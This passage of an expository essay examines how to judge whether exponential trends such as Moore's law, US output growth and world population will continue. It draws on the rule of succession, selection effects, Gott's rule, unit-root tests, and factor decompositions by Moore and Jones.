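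With only four cases, the forecast depends heavily on the prior. Someone who initially expected rescues to arrive about one time in four might use a prior equivalent to a uniform one plus two observed failures. After the same four successes, that person would give the next rescue a 5/8 probability of arriving and the next four a 21% probability of all arriving. Someone who started with the uniform prior and updated on the same record would give those four more than twice that probability.

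### Trends that nobody discusses

People rarely study trends that ended early. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises because only some cases are examined. Tuomi's list is subject to this effect, because a list of rescues cannot include occasions when no rescue came.

If a million trends each have a 10% chance of being rescued from any given crisis, about 100 of them survive four crises. If the chance is 90%, about 656,000 do. Either way there are survivors for people to discuss, and every one of them has been rescued four times out of four. Someone who sees only one survivor therefore cannot tell whether trends are generally fragile or robust, and the probabilities return to the uniform prior's 1/2 for the next rescue and 1/5 for all of the next four.

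This result assumes that all the trends have the same chance of surviving a crisis. Suppose instead that each trend has its own chance, and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Of a million trends, about 200,000 would then survive four crises, and about 167,000 of those would survive a fifth. That is five sixths, the same as in the original calculation, even though we looked only at survivors. The crises have ended most of the fragile trends, so a trend that is still going is probably one of the sturdier ones.

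The right assumption depends on the claim. Kurzweil's general claim is about evolutionary processes as a class, so they all share the chance in question, and a process chosen because it survived provides almost no evidence about that chance. He would need to count the evolutionary processes that stalled. Someone who claims only that computing is unusually sturdy can keep the figure of 5/6, but then can't rely on a law that is supposed to hold for everything that evolves.

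In practice the selection is incomplete, because people do write about trends that failed, particularly expensive ones. The true figures for a shared chance would then lie between the two extremes. A researcher could narrow the range by listing trends from old forecasts before checking which of them continued.

### Trends that produce their own rescues

The calculation assumes that the rescues were independent of each other and that each had the same chance of happening. If Kurzweil's market argument is right, this assumption is false, because the trend lowered prices, which helped create each new market.

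Suppose instead that we give equal odds to two hypotheses. Either the trend produces its own rescues and each has a 95% chance, or rescues are luck and each has a 50% chance. Four successes in a row have a probability of 81% on the first hypothesis and 6% on the second, a ratio of 13 to 1, so seeing them raises our confidence in the first from 50% to 93%. The next rescue then has a 92% chance and the next four together have a 76% chance, compared with 83% and 56% under the uniform prior. The selection effect still applies, so if we would have seen four successes on either hypothesis, they are not evidence for one over the other.

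Rescues with a common cause can also fail together. If they all depend on buyers responding to lower prices, every later rescue becomes less likely once buyers stop responding. We could learn little about this risk from past rescues, because they all happened while buyers were still responding. If the chance of such saturation is 20%, and no rescue would follow it, the 76% falls to about 61%.

People's beliefs can sustain a trend, as prices can. Jordan discusses self-fulfilling prophecies, in which people act on an expectation and so bring it about. If a chip maker expects its rivals to double their density on schedule, it has a strong reason to spend whatever it takes to keep up, and that spending helps keep everyone on schedule. This makes the trend more robust than one produced by a run of lucky accidents, but it also makes the trend depend on confidence. If enough firms came to doubt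 the next doubling, they might invest less and so prevent it.

Jordan notes that prophecies can also be self-defeating. The chip slump of the mid-1980s is close to an example, since manufacturers' preparations for a shortage helped produce a glut.

### Which cases to count

Every figure so far depends on a choice of reference class, the set of past cases from which we estimate a probability. Any trend belongs to many reference classes. Moore's law is a trend in chips, in computing and in manufacturing, and it is also a trend with a famous name. Trends may have lasted for different lengths of time in each class.

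The table applies the rule of succession to several ways of counting. After s successes in n cases, the rule puts the chance of a success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The third row counts the four hardware trends described at the start. Transistor counts kept growing exponentially, while clock speed, DRAM capacity and hard-drive prices faltered.

| What we count | Record | Chance of success next time |
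|---|---|---|
| Tuomi's four rescues | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| The same four, with the delay of the 1960s and the slump of the 1980s as failures | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Four hardware trends, with continued exponential growth as success | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| Years from 1959 to 2003 in which the trend did not end | 44 of 44 | 98% for one year, 82% for ten |

The first two rows are about the next crisis, the third is about a trend picked from a group, and the last is about the passage of time. These are different questions, but any of the rows could be cited as "the historical record" in an argument, so someone who wanted a particular answer could choose the row that supports it.

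The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice for an insurer, who has data on thousands of people of the same age and occupation. For a technological trend, the narrow classes contain only a handful of cases, while the wide ones mix computers with things that have little in common with them. There is no formula for trading off relevance against the number of cases, but a forecaster can at least choose the class before seeing the result and report how much the answer changes with a different class.

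The choice of reference class can introduce selection bias. A class of "famous exponential trends" probably excludes trends that ended early, since a trend usually has to last a while to become famous. "Trends that forecasters projected in 1970" would be a safer class, because nobody in 1970 knew which would survive.

### Judging a trend by its age alone

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to avoid choosing a reference class in a 1993 paper, *Implications of the Copernican Principle for Our Future Prospects*. He assumed that there is nothing special about the moment at which we observe something, so that we are equally likely to be at any point in its total lifetime. Let f be the fraction of the lifetime that has already passed. The ratio of the time remaining to the time elapsed is then (1 − f)/f. This exceeds some number k whenever f is less than 1/(1 + k), and since f is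 equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1,

P(remaining time > k × current age) = 1/(1 + k)

With k = 1, there is a 50% chance that the remaining time is at least as long as the current age. There is also a 50% chance that f is between 1/4 and 3/4, which means the remaining time is between a third of the current age and three times the current age. Gott's best-known example is the Berlin Wall. He saw it in 1969, when it was eight years old, and his rule gave a 50% chance that it would last between about 2.7 and 24 more years. It fell 20 years later, within that range.

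For a trend with four past rescues, the rule gives a probability of 4/5 for the next rescue and 1/2 for all of the next four, both slightly lower than under the uniform prior. So a forecaster who knows only a trend's age reaches a similar estimate to one who knows only its run of successes.

In the 2003 debate, the estimate of the trend's remaining life depends on when the trend began, so Kurzweil could more than double the estimate by putting older machines on the chart. If the trend started with Moore's 1959 chip, it was 44 years old, and the 50% range for its remaining life was 15 to 132 years. If it started with the census machines of 1890, it was 113 years old, and the range was 38 to 339 years.

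The forecast from Gott's rule also depends on whether we measure a trend's age in years or in doublings, and the rule does not specify which to use. On Kurzweil's fitted curve, computing power per $1,000 doubled about 48 times between 1900 and 2000. If we measure age in years, the rule gives an even chance of at least another hundred years of growth. If we measure it in doublings, the rule gives an even chance of at least another 48 doublings, which would take only about 44 years if growth kept accelerating along the same curve.

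In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), the physicist Carlton Caves argued that the rule is reasonable only when we know nothing about how long such things usually last, which is rarely the case. He listed dogs whose ages he knew and offered to bet Gott that the oldest, all over ten, would not live to twice their current age. Under the rule, each of them has an even chance of living that long, but anyone who knows how long dogs usually live would take Caves's side of the bet.

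The philosopher Elliott Sober objected in 2003 that the assumption of a random moment is an empirical claim about how observers come to observe things, and can be false. Gott himself accepted that some moments are special. A wedding guest, for example, shouldn't use the rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because guests are there to see it begin. Debates about trends may have the opposite bias. If people start to argue about a trend when it shows signs of trouble, the debate will tend to come late in the trend's life, and the rule will overestimate how long it has left.

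Gott's rule also implies that a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it ages. Its hazard rate, the chance per year that a surviving trend ends, is roughly one divided by its age in years, or about 2.3% at 44 years and 0.9% at 113. That may be right when age is a sign of sturdiness. But an exponential trend with a fixed physical limit gets closer to that limit with every doubling, so its risk of ending grows with age.

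## Do shocks pass, or do they move the path for good?

If a quantity resumes its old growth rate after a shock but never makes up the ground it lost, projections of its earlier trend can still be badly wrong. Economists have argued since the early 1980s about whether national output makes up such losses. Output is a good test case because its records are long and include many crashes. The two competing models look almost the same on a logarithmic chart, but only one predicts that output will return to its earlier path after a bad year.

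### Two models of a straight line

Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of the quantity in year t, so that y rises by g each year when the quantity grows exponentially at the rate g. In the trend-line model,

y(t) = a + g·t + u(t), with u(t) = ρ·u(t − 1) + e(t)

The line a + g·t is fixed, u(t) is the gap between the quantity and the line, and e(t) is the year's shock. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share of last year's gap that remains. If ρ is 0.7, then 30% of any gap closes each year. In a random walk with drift,

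y(t) = y(t − 1) + g + e(t)

In this equation, the series has no trend line to return to. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended and adds the usual growth and a new shock. The trend-line model becomes a random walk when ρ equals 1, because the whole gap then carries over from each year to the next. Economists say such a series has a unit root, and they test for a random walk by checking whether ρ could be 1.

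Suppose output normally grows 2% a year and a shock cuts it by 10%. The table shows how far output then lies below the path it would otherwise have followed. The columns cover a temporary departure (the trend-line model with ρ = 0.7), a level shift, and a level shift combined with a fall in growth to 1.5% a year.

| Years after the shock | Trend line | Random walk with drift | Random walk with slower growth |
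|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 7.1% | 10% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 10% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 10% | 14.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 10% | 29.6% |

Just after the crash, a forecaster who trusts the trend line expects output to grow by about 5.3% in the next year, because it should move back toward the line. One who believes in the random walk expects the usual 2%. They also disagree about how uncertain distant forecasts are. Around a trend line, the effects of old shocks fade, so a forecast for year 50 is almost as certain as one for year 10. In a random walk, the effects accumulate, so the uncertainty keeps growing.

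### Nelson and Plosser's random walks

Most economists used to assume that output followed a trend line. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested that assumption on 14 long annual series for the United States, including real output and industrial production. They could not reject the hypothesis of a random walk for 13 of them.

Failing to reject a random walk is only weak evidence for one. The test assumes that ρ is 1 and measures how surprising the data would then be. Data that are unsurprising under that assumption may be equally unsurprising if output returns slowly to a trend line. If ρ is 0.95, half of a gap takes 13.5 years to close, so even a century of data contains only a few chances to observe this. The choice between the models still matters. Rudebusch (1992), in *Trends and Random Walks in Macroeconomic Time Series*, re-examined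 the same evidence and found that for many of the series the two fitted models describe very different behavior.

The result can also depend on how much history the test covers. The economist Menzie Chinn recalled in Econbrowser's *Interesting Econometric Result of the Day* that he and Yin-Wong Cheung had tested US output over two periods. They could reject neither the random walk nor the trend line with quarterly data from the Second World War to 1994, but when they used annual data from 1869 to 1994, they rejected the random walk and could not reject the trend line.

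### Perron's two exceptions

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that a single large event could have made the earlier tests give the wrong result. If output follows a trend line that one crash lowered for good, an economist who fits one unbroken line to the entire record will find output mostly above it before the crash and mostly below it afterwards. Gaps that last for decades look like shocks that never fade, so the test fails to reject the random walk. Perron showed that a longer record does not correct this error.

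His remedy was to put the break into the equation. For a drop in level at date T, it becomes

y(t) = a + g·t + d·D(t) + u(t)

where D(t) is 0 up to T and 1 afterwards, and d is the size of the jump. To let the growth rate change instead, we can replace d·D(t) with c·(t − T)·D(t), which makes the slope g + c after T. Perron used a jump in level at the 1929 crash for Nelson and Plosser's series, and a change of slope at the 1973 oil shock for quarterly US output since the war. He then rejected the random walk for 11 of the 14 series, and for postwar output as well. On his reading, 1929 and 1973 were the only shocks with lasting effects, and output made up its losses from all the others.

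Perron wrote that this conclusion follows "if one is ready to postulate" that the two events came from outside the process that generates ordinary ups and downs.

Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, were unwilling to accept Perron's assumption that the break dates could be taken as given. By 1989 it was well known that output had collapsed after 1929 and that growth had slowed after 1973. Someone who picks a break date knowing this, but tests as if the date had been chosen without looking at the data, will find breaks too easily. Zivot and Andrews instead tried each possible date, kept the one that gave the strongest evidence against a random walk, and applied a stricter standard to allow for the search. Of ten series for which Perron had rejected the random walk, they could no longer reject it for four. For several others, including real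 output and industrial production, the evidence against the random walk was stronger than in Perron's tests.

Postwar output is one of the series for which Perron rejected the random walk but Zivot and Andrews, using the same 1947–86 data, did not. Cushman (2016), in *A Unit Root in Postwar U.S. Real GDP Still Cannot Be Rejected*, lists both results in a survey of such tests. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, had already argued that the statistical evidence for a break in the postwar trend was too weak.

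*The Unit Root Hypothesis in Long-Term Output*, a study of 16 countries, found two breaks in three quarters of its data. It rejected the random walk in 50% more cases when it allowed two breaks than when it allowed one. Most of the breaks were changes in level.

Adding breaks to a trend line always improves its fit. A line with a new jump in level every year would fit any record perfectly, but it would then be a random walk, which is a series whose level shifts every year. So the two camps agree that some shocks are permanent, but disagree about how often those shocks occur. Perron put the number for the United States at about two in a century.

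### What it costs to call a shock exceptional

Perron's model may well describe the past correctly. A forecaster who uses it also needs to either assume that nothing like 1929 will happen during the forecast period or say how likely such a shock is.

In a hypothetical century, the shocks in 99 of the years have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 2%, and in the remaining year output falls 30%. The standard deviation over all 100 years is 3.6%. Excluding the crash as exceptional lowers it to 2%, which removes almost half of the apparent uncertainty.

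Luo and Startz (2014), in *Is it one break or ongoing permanent shocks*, found something similar in real data on US output. They estimated a separate model for a break in growth at each possible quarter, and weighted the results by how well the data supported each model. Their best estimate of the break date was the start of 2006. Allowing for this break made the remaining permanent shocks look significantly smaller, but they still could not tell from the data whether permanent or passing shocks mattered more.

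Treating crises as exceptions can also inflate the expected growth rate. Suppose an economy grows 2.25% a year in calm years and permanently loses 10% of its output in a crisis once every 40 years. Its long-run growth averages about 2% a year. A trend fitted only to the calm years and extended for a century will end up about 30% too high.

Either side of an argument about a trend can label an event a special circumstance to help its case. A defender of Moore's law might set aside the chip slump of the mid-1980s as a one-off, while a critic might set aside the personal computer and the internet as lucky rescues. Each excludes events that count against their view, so the remaining record supports the conclusion they started with.

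So the label needs a justification other than the size of the event. One justification is that the cause cannot recur, as with a change in how a statistical office measures output. A financial crash is harder to exclude, because there have been so many. In his general reply to Tuomi, Kurzweil treats special circumstances as a normal part of any trend's history, which counts against excluding them. A forecaster who accepts this reply should include them when estimating how far a quantity strays from its trend.

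### The American trend line

The best evidence for steadiness comes from Charles Jones's *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (1995). Jones imagines an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US output per person from 1880 to 1929 and uses it to forecast 1987. The forecast is only about 5% too high. Output per person grew 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% a year from then until 1987.

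At those rates, 5% is less than three years' growth. The forecast covered 58 years that included the Depression, a world war and the oil shocks, and it did not require knowing about any of them in advance.

Jones's figures imply that annual growth typically differed from its average by about 4 percentage points. If output were a random walk, with independent and permanent shocks of that size, it would typically be around 30% away from its expected path after 58 years. Even a forecaster who knew the true growth rate would then have about a one-in-eight chance of missing by 5% or less. The small miss therefore favors the trend line, but not strongly, since a one-in-eight event is not rare.

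This is in some tension with Perron, who treated the 1929 crash as a permanent drop in level. If the crash permanently lowered US output per person by a large amount, later gains must have made up for nearly all of the loss. We can't tell from Jones's endpoint whether output was drawn back to its old trend line or permanent gains happened to cancel permanent losses.

Jones also warned that his estimates were imprecise. The measured difference in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 was less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.69 to +1.88 points. Growth started at about 1.8% a year, so the interval covers everything from a near stop to a doubling. It is this wide because growth varies so much from year to year that even a century of data gives only a rough estimate of the average.

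Extending the pre-1929 line would almost certainly have given far too low a forecast for Japan, where average growth was 4 percentage points higher in 1950–87 than in 1900–1929. Jones tested 14 other rich countries and found a significant upward shift in average growth after the Second World War in six of them: Australia, Austria, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. All except Australia had suffered badly in the war. Jones suggests that with so many factories and machines destroyed, new ones were unusually productive, so growth jumped and then slowed as the countries recovered.

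So there is a selection effect here too, since the United States is the usual example partly *because* its line is so straight.

Even the US trend is not perfectly steady. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) calls the constant trend "only an approximation." Growth averaged 2.20% a year in the 1950s and 1960s and 1.74% after 1970, a difference that would compound to about 26% over 50 years. Over a longer period, the approximation still looks good. A later chart by Jones shows income per person rising nearly 17-fold from 1870 to 2014, close to what 2% a year would give. Growth stayed that steady partly because the number of researchers grew rapidly.

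### Output lost in crises

Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, studied a large panel of rich, developing and formerly communist countries and found that output losses from financial crises, and from some kinds of political crisis, were highly persistent. Countries made up part of the loss after civil wars but showed no significant rebound after financial crises.

*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) reports that, in a sample of 190 countries, the lasting loss was about 5% after a balance of payments crisis (in which a country struggles to pay what it owes abroad), 10% after a banking crisis, and 15% when both came together. Using data for 1974–2012, the paper extends the conclusion to recessions of every type, including those that began with small policy mistakes.

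In an earlier working paper, Cerra and Saxena link wars, crises and other negative shocks to slower long-run growth as well as lost output. That would put some countries in the last column of the table of the 10% fall, where the shortfall keeps widening.

These are averages, and outcomes have varied widely between countries. Sweden after 1991 and South Korea after 1997 returned to their old growth rates without recovering the initial loss. Thailand's growth remained slower after 1997. Turkey eventually returned to the trend it had followed before its 2000 crisis, and Mexico surpassed its old trend after 1994. Teulings and Zubanov, in *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, add that standard estimates of this kind are very sensitive to the assumed form of the underlying process, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

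A trend can be as steady as the American one even if shocks cause permanent losses, because the slope Jones measured already included any losses from the banking panics between 1880 and 1929.

A permanent loss also matters less when the trend is faster. An economy growing 2% a year needs a little over five years to grow back a 10% loss, while a quantity that doubles every two years needs less than four months. Computing can therefore absorb level shifts that would seriously damage an economy.

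### The recovery after 2009

In early 2009, the new Obama administration forecast that US output in 2013 would be 15.6% above its 2008 level, while a panel of private forecasters expected about 9%. The Harvard economist Greg Mankiw objected that output might have a unit root, in which case fast growth need not follow a slump. Paul Krugman replied that appealing to unit roots here involved "a bit of deliberate obtuseness." He thought economists could tell a slump from a slowdown in productivity (*Dueling forecasts*, Atlanta Fed macroblog, 2009).

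Mankiw offered Krugman a bet on the 15.6% figure. When the 2013 data came in, the economist Scott Sumner wrote in *The forces of evil easily triumph over Krugman and DeLong*, on TheMoneyIllusion, that Mankiw had "won by a landslide."

This was a bad result for the trend line, but it doesn't prove that the recession did permanent damage. If Luo and Startz are right that growth slowed in 2006, part of the shortfall came from a change that began nearly two years before the recession. The recession may have hidden a slowdown that was already under way, as the Thai floods may have hidden a slowdown in the decline of hard-drive prices.

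Cushman tried to settle the statistical question for the postwar period. Twelve of the 33 published results he surveyed had rejected the random walk, but researchers who run many tests will get some rejections by chance. Ten independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false rejection. Cushman ran 42 tests on the same data and corrected for their number. Taken together, they did not reject the random walk at the 5% level. He ended the data in 2007 so that the recession could not bias the result toward the random walk. He concedes that failing to reject is not a strong result.

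Cushman's comparison of forecasts is more informative. He checked how well different models would have forecast the recovery from each of seven US recessions. Output more or less returned to its earlier trend after three of them (those beginning in 1969, 1980 and 1981), showed no tendency to return after another three (1973, 1990 and 2007), and followed an ambiguous path after the 2001 recession. The table gives the average size of the forecast errors for three of the models.

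| Forecasting model | All seven recessions | Without 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| Output returns to a trend line | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Every shock has a permanent effect | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Output and consumption together separate permanent from passing shocks | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Of the two simple models, the one with only permanent shocks slightly beats the trend line when all seven recessions are in the sample. If the 2007–09 recession is dropped as "an extraordinary event," a possibility Cushman raises, the trend line is clearly better.

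The model in the last row performs best either way. The economist John Cochrane devised it in 1994. It assumes that households adjust their spending to the income they expect in the long run. If output falls but they keep buying services and everyday goods as before, they probably expect the loss to pass. If they cut back too, the loss is more likely to last. Cushman estimates that the permanent shocks were on average smaller than the passing ones at first, but that two years later their effect on output was more than three times as large.

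A forecaster of a technological trend could look for a similar signal in what producers do after a shock. After the Thai floods, for example, manufacturers' orders for equipment to make denser drives might have shown whether they expected the old rate of improvement to resume.

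## How can one tell which circumstances a trend needs?

Any long trend depends on more circumstances than a forecaster could check, but most of them make little difference. The forecaster can sometimes use arithmetic to find the ones that matter. If the quantity is a product of several factors, the growth of each factor shows how much it contributed to the trend. The forecaster can then ask whether an important factor can be used up, and whether anything could replace it.

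### Splitting a trend into factors

A country's grain harvest is the area of its farmland multiplied by the yield per acre. If area and yield each double every 40 years, the harvest doubles every 20 years. In general, when a quantity with doubling time d is the product of factors with doubling times d1, d2 and so on,

1/d = 1/d1 + 1/d2 + ...

because multiplying the factors adds their logarithms.

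Suppose the farmers then run out of new land. The harvest keeps growing, but it now doubles every 40 years. The growth rate has changed without any shock. A chart of past harvests would not show the change in advance, because the line stays straight until the land is gone. A forecaster who had plotted area and yield separately, and knew how much land the country had, could have predicted it.

### Moore's forecast of 1975

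Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, did this for chips by splitting the growth in components per chip into the three factors already mentioned. The table converts these factors into doublings.

| Factor | Growth, 1959–75 | Doublings | Years per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20-fold | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Finer dimensions | 32-fold | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| "Cleverness" | 100-fold | 6.6 | 2.4 |
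| All three | 64,000-fold | 16.0 | 1.0 |

Moore could measure the first two factors directly. Chip areas were known, and for dimensions he averaged the width of the lines on a chip and the spaces between them. That average shrank from about 25 micrometers in 1961 to 5 in 1975. Components a fifth as long and a fifth as wide take up a twenty-fifth of the area, so 25 times as many fit in the same space. A line fitted through his data gave a 32-fold increase for the full sixteen years. He attributed the remaining growth to cleverness.

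He then asked whether each factor could continue. Larger chips were more likely to contain a flaw, but he saw nothing fundamental about flaws, so manufacturers could keep reducing them as long as it was profitable. He extrapolated that a chip in 1980 would be about 0.3 inches square, which would fit easily on the three-inch wafers already in use. He expected no basic problem with finer dimensions until lines were a micrometer wide or less, which left room for at least as large a gain as in the previous fifteen years.

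Moore thought cleverness, by contrast, could add another factor of four at most, or two more doublings after the 6.6 it had already supplied. Cleverness had consisted largely of removing wasted space between components. Moore's 1975 example was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory that passes electric charge along a row of closely packed electrodes, and it had almost no wasted space left.

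Without cleverness, chip size and finer dimensions give 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore forecast one every two years. He explained the difference in a later lecture, *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995). These two factors had contributed nearer 60% of the progress, but he didn't think the data were good enough to support that figure, so he called it half, which reduced the old rate of one doubling a year to one every two years.

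The lecture also describes a mistake in Moore's forecast. He allowed about five years for the slope to change because he knew that Intel had a CCD memory with four times the capacity nearly ready and was working on another with sixteen times the capacity. These would have kept the industry on the old trend line for a while. But stray alpha particles from the packaging could erase the charge that stored a bit, CCDs were especially sensitive to them, and the new memories never reached the market. Growth slowed immediately, to a rate very close to the one that chip size and finer dimensions implied. Moore concluded that he had relied on "too much information", since his forecast would have been more accurate if he had not known about the coming memories.

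Tuomi's doubts about the 1975 component count matter little here. In the 1995 lecture, Moore gives the CCD 32,000 components, which halves the total and removes one doubling. Cleverness was calculated as the growth left over after the other two factors, so the whole correction comes out of its share, which falls from 6.6 doublings to 5.6. The forecast depended only on the other two factors, whose 9.3 doublings are unchanged.

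### Slowdown or correction?

Tuomi reads Moore's 1975 paper as predicting a slowdown. If Tuomi is right, the best-known exponential trend in technology slowed because one of the circumstances it depended on ended, and Moore foresaw this. Kurzweil took the two-year figure to be a correction of Moore's earlier estimate, which would mean that Moore had measured the slope badly the first time.

Moore's 1975 text supports Tuomi. Moore opens by saying that complexity had roughly doubled every year since the first integrated circuits, so he had no error to correct. He writes of cleverness that "we are approaching a limit that must slow the rate of progress," and he expects the rate to change slope in the next few years. Two decades later, in an interview that Semiconductor Digest published as *Moore's Law extended*, he again described the 1975 revision as a prediction that growth would slow.

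Kurzweil's reading better describes the chips people were buying. According to Tuomi, Intel sold the CCD for only a few months. The 8080, a general-purpose processor Intel introduced in 1974, had 4,500 transistors. The count doubled about every 17 months between the 50 to 60 components Moore plotted for 1965 and the 8080, so revising the doubling time to two years would be a smaller change. But memory chips are denser than processors, so this comparison probably understates how far the technology had advanced.

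### Steady growth from rising shares

Jones split the growth of US output per hour between 1950 and 1993, which averaged 2% a year, into its sources and found that most of it came from factors that cannot keep rising. The trend in US output per person therefore seems to have needed special support, although its nearly straight line suggests otherwise.

His model rests on a property of ideas. A new tractor helps one farmer, but everyone can use a new idea at once, so incomes depend on the total number of ideas. That in turn depends on how many people are looking for them. Leaving out two small terms for capital and for workers moving into research, growth in output per hour is

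g = 0.07 · s + γ · r + γ · n

where s is the number of years of schooling the average adult gains each year, r is the growth rate of the share of workers who do research, and n is the growth rate of the labor force. The last two cover the five largest rich economies together, because American firms can use ideas from any of them. The 0.07 comes from studies of wages, which suggest that an extra year of school makes a worker about 7% more productive. The number γ measures how strongly output responds to research effort, and Jones set it at 0.268 so that the parts added up to the observed total.

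Average schooling rose from about 8.5 years to 12.5 over the period, a gain of 0.09 years annually, and contributed about 0.63 percentage points of growth. The research share grew 3.6% a year and contributed 0.97 points. The labor force grew 1.2% a year and contributed 0.32 points. Fernald and Jones (2014) repeated the exercise in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* for a longer period and with a broader measure of workers' skills.

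| Source of growth | Jones, 1950–93 | Fernald and Jones, 1950–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| More education and skill | 32% | 20% |
| Larger share of workers in research | 49% | 58% |
| More people | 16% | 21% |

Years of schooling cannot rise beyond a lifetime, and the share of workers doing research cannot rise above 100%. In the model, only the source of growth in the last row can continue indefinitely, and only if population keeps growing. On its own, it would have produced growth of about 0.3% a year. At that rate, incomes would take more than 200 years to double, compared with 35 years at 2%.

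Jones therefore distinguishes a *constant* growth path, on which growth happens to be steady, from a *balanced* one, which could last forever. Either path would produce a century of steady growth, so the straight American line is much less reassuring evidence that the trend can last.

The end of a support would also be hard to notice. Jones calculates that if the research share stopped rising, productivity growth would take about 26 years to fall by half under typical assumptions, though his estimates range from 3 to 82 years. Education is a sharper warning, because Fernald and Jones show that years of schooling rose much more slowly for Americans born after 1950 and had stopped rising for the most recent generations in their data.

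Jones's own papers offer several replies to this gloomy accounting, the strongest of which is historical. The economic historian Paul David found that much of nineteenth-century American growth came from a rising rate of investment in physical capital, which is also a share that cannot rise forever. When that rise ended, growth did not fall, because education and research took over as sources of growth. An economist who decomposed the trend in 1890 would have correctly seen that one source of growth was running out, and might well have wrongly forecast a slowdown.

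Another reply is that the research workforce is still far from its upper limit. Less than 1% of workers in the rich economies did research by the official definition, and China and India together have more than a third of the world's people. Fernald and Jones cite an estimate that China produced almost no science and engineering doctorates in 1978 but 25% more than the United States by 2010. They also point out that nobody knows whether new ideas will get harder or easier to find, and that machines might replace some workers altogether, which could raise growth.

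One can also doubt the accounting, because Jones chose γ to make the total come out right, so any growth with a cause outside his model gets credited to research and population. He tested this and found that even if a quarter of growth came from elsewhere, education and research would still explain at least 60%. The qualitative result is therefore fairly robust, though the exact shares aren't. In *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (2023), Jones again calls rising education and rising investment in ideas temporary sources of growth.

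He doesn't give a date. An early version of the 2002 paper was titled "The Upcoming Slowdown in U.S. Economic Growth," but the published title doesn't mention a slowdown.

Moore applied the same reasoning to the chip industry's revenue in his 1995 lecture. Chips made up about 0.1% of world output in 1986. On the existing trend, they would reach 1% by about 2005, 10% by about 2025, and all of it by the middle of the century. "Clearly industry growth has to roll off," he said, adding that anything much over 1% would surprise him. His estimate was a judgment based on the size of older industries such as cars, but it gave forecasters a figure to monitor. Tuomi's argument about computing's growing share of the economy lacked an estimate of this kind.

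### The population forecast for November 2026

Population growth is the one support in Jones's model that could last, and it has a famous failed forecast of its own. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted a curve to estimates of world population covering roughly two thousand years:

N(t) = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87 (Friday, 13 November 2026), the denominator shrinks to zero and the population becomes infinite.

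This is faster than exponential growth, because the growth rate rises. On the curve it equals 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which was about 1.5% a year in 1960 and would be 3.7% in 2000. Each doubling of the population roughly doubles its growth rate. Von Foerster and his colleagues explained this by arguing that most species compete for a fixed supply of food, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population gets better at keeping its members alive. Kurzweil describes the same kind of feedback for technology.

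The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates.

| Date | Curve (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Mid-1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Mid-1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Mid-2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Mid-2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| Mid-2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| Early October 2026 | about 1,700 | 8.3 |

For three decades the world had more people than the curve predicted. Someone who checked the forecast against population size in 1990 would have found it accurate, if anything slightly low. But the growth rate had peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and had been falling for about twenty years. It is now under 1%.

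The birth rate was the condition that changed. The feedback depended on people using their growing ability to produce food and medicine to have more surviving children. Women had about five children on average in the mid-1960s and now have a little over two. As more children survived, parents wanted fewer of them. Girls also stayed at school longer, and contraception spread. These changes happened over decades rather than as a shock, in both rich and poor countries, while nearly everything else the trend depended on improved.

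Splitting population growth into births and deaths would have shown in 1960 that the curve had to fail by about the end of the century, unless women started having far more children. Around 1950 the world had about 37 births and 20 deaths a year for every thousand people. Most of the recent acceleration in growth had come from falling deaths, and the death rate cannot go below zero. If births had stayed at 37 per thousand and nobody had died, the population would have grown 3.7% a year. The curve requires that rate in 2000 and higher rates afterwards. This calculation would not have predicted that births would fall, which happened before growth reached that limit.

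A plain exponential would have been much less wrong. Growth of 2% a year from 1960 gives about 11 billion people today, a third too many, while the accelerating curve is off by a factor of 200. A forecast that extrapolates an accelerating growth rate can fail in more ways, because it relies on the feedback behind the acceleration as well as on growth itself.

Lower births also weaken the source of growth in the last row of Jones's accounts, which looked permanent but may end. Jones's *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022) points out that growth models based on ideas usually assume a constant or growing population. In rich countries, women already have too few children to replace their own generation.

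### Separating demand from the passage of time

Chip areas and years of schooling can be measured separately, but when causes rise together, a decomposition may not be able to separate them. The dispute about chip prices centers on this difficulty, since prices fell while sales rose and either could have caused the other.

A common rule, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed in the 1930s, is that the cost of making one unit falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. If Z is that running total, and costs also fall at a steady rate a for reasons unrelated to production, then

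cost = C · Z^(−b) · e^(−a·t)

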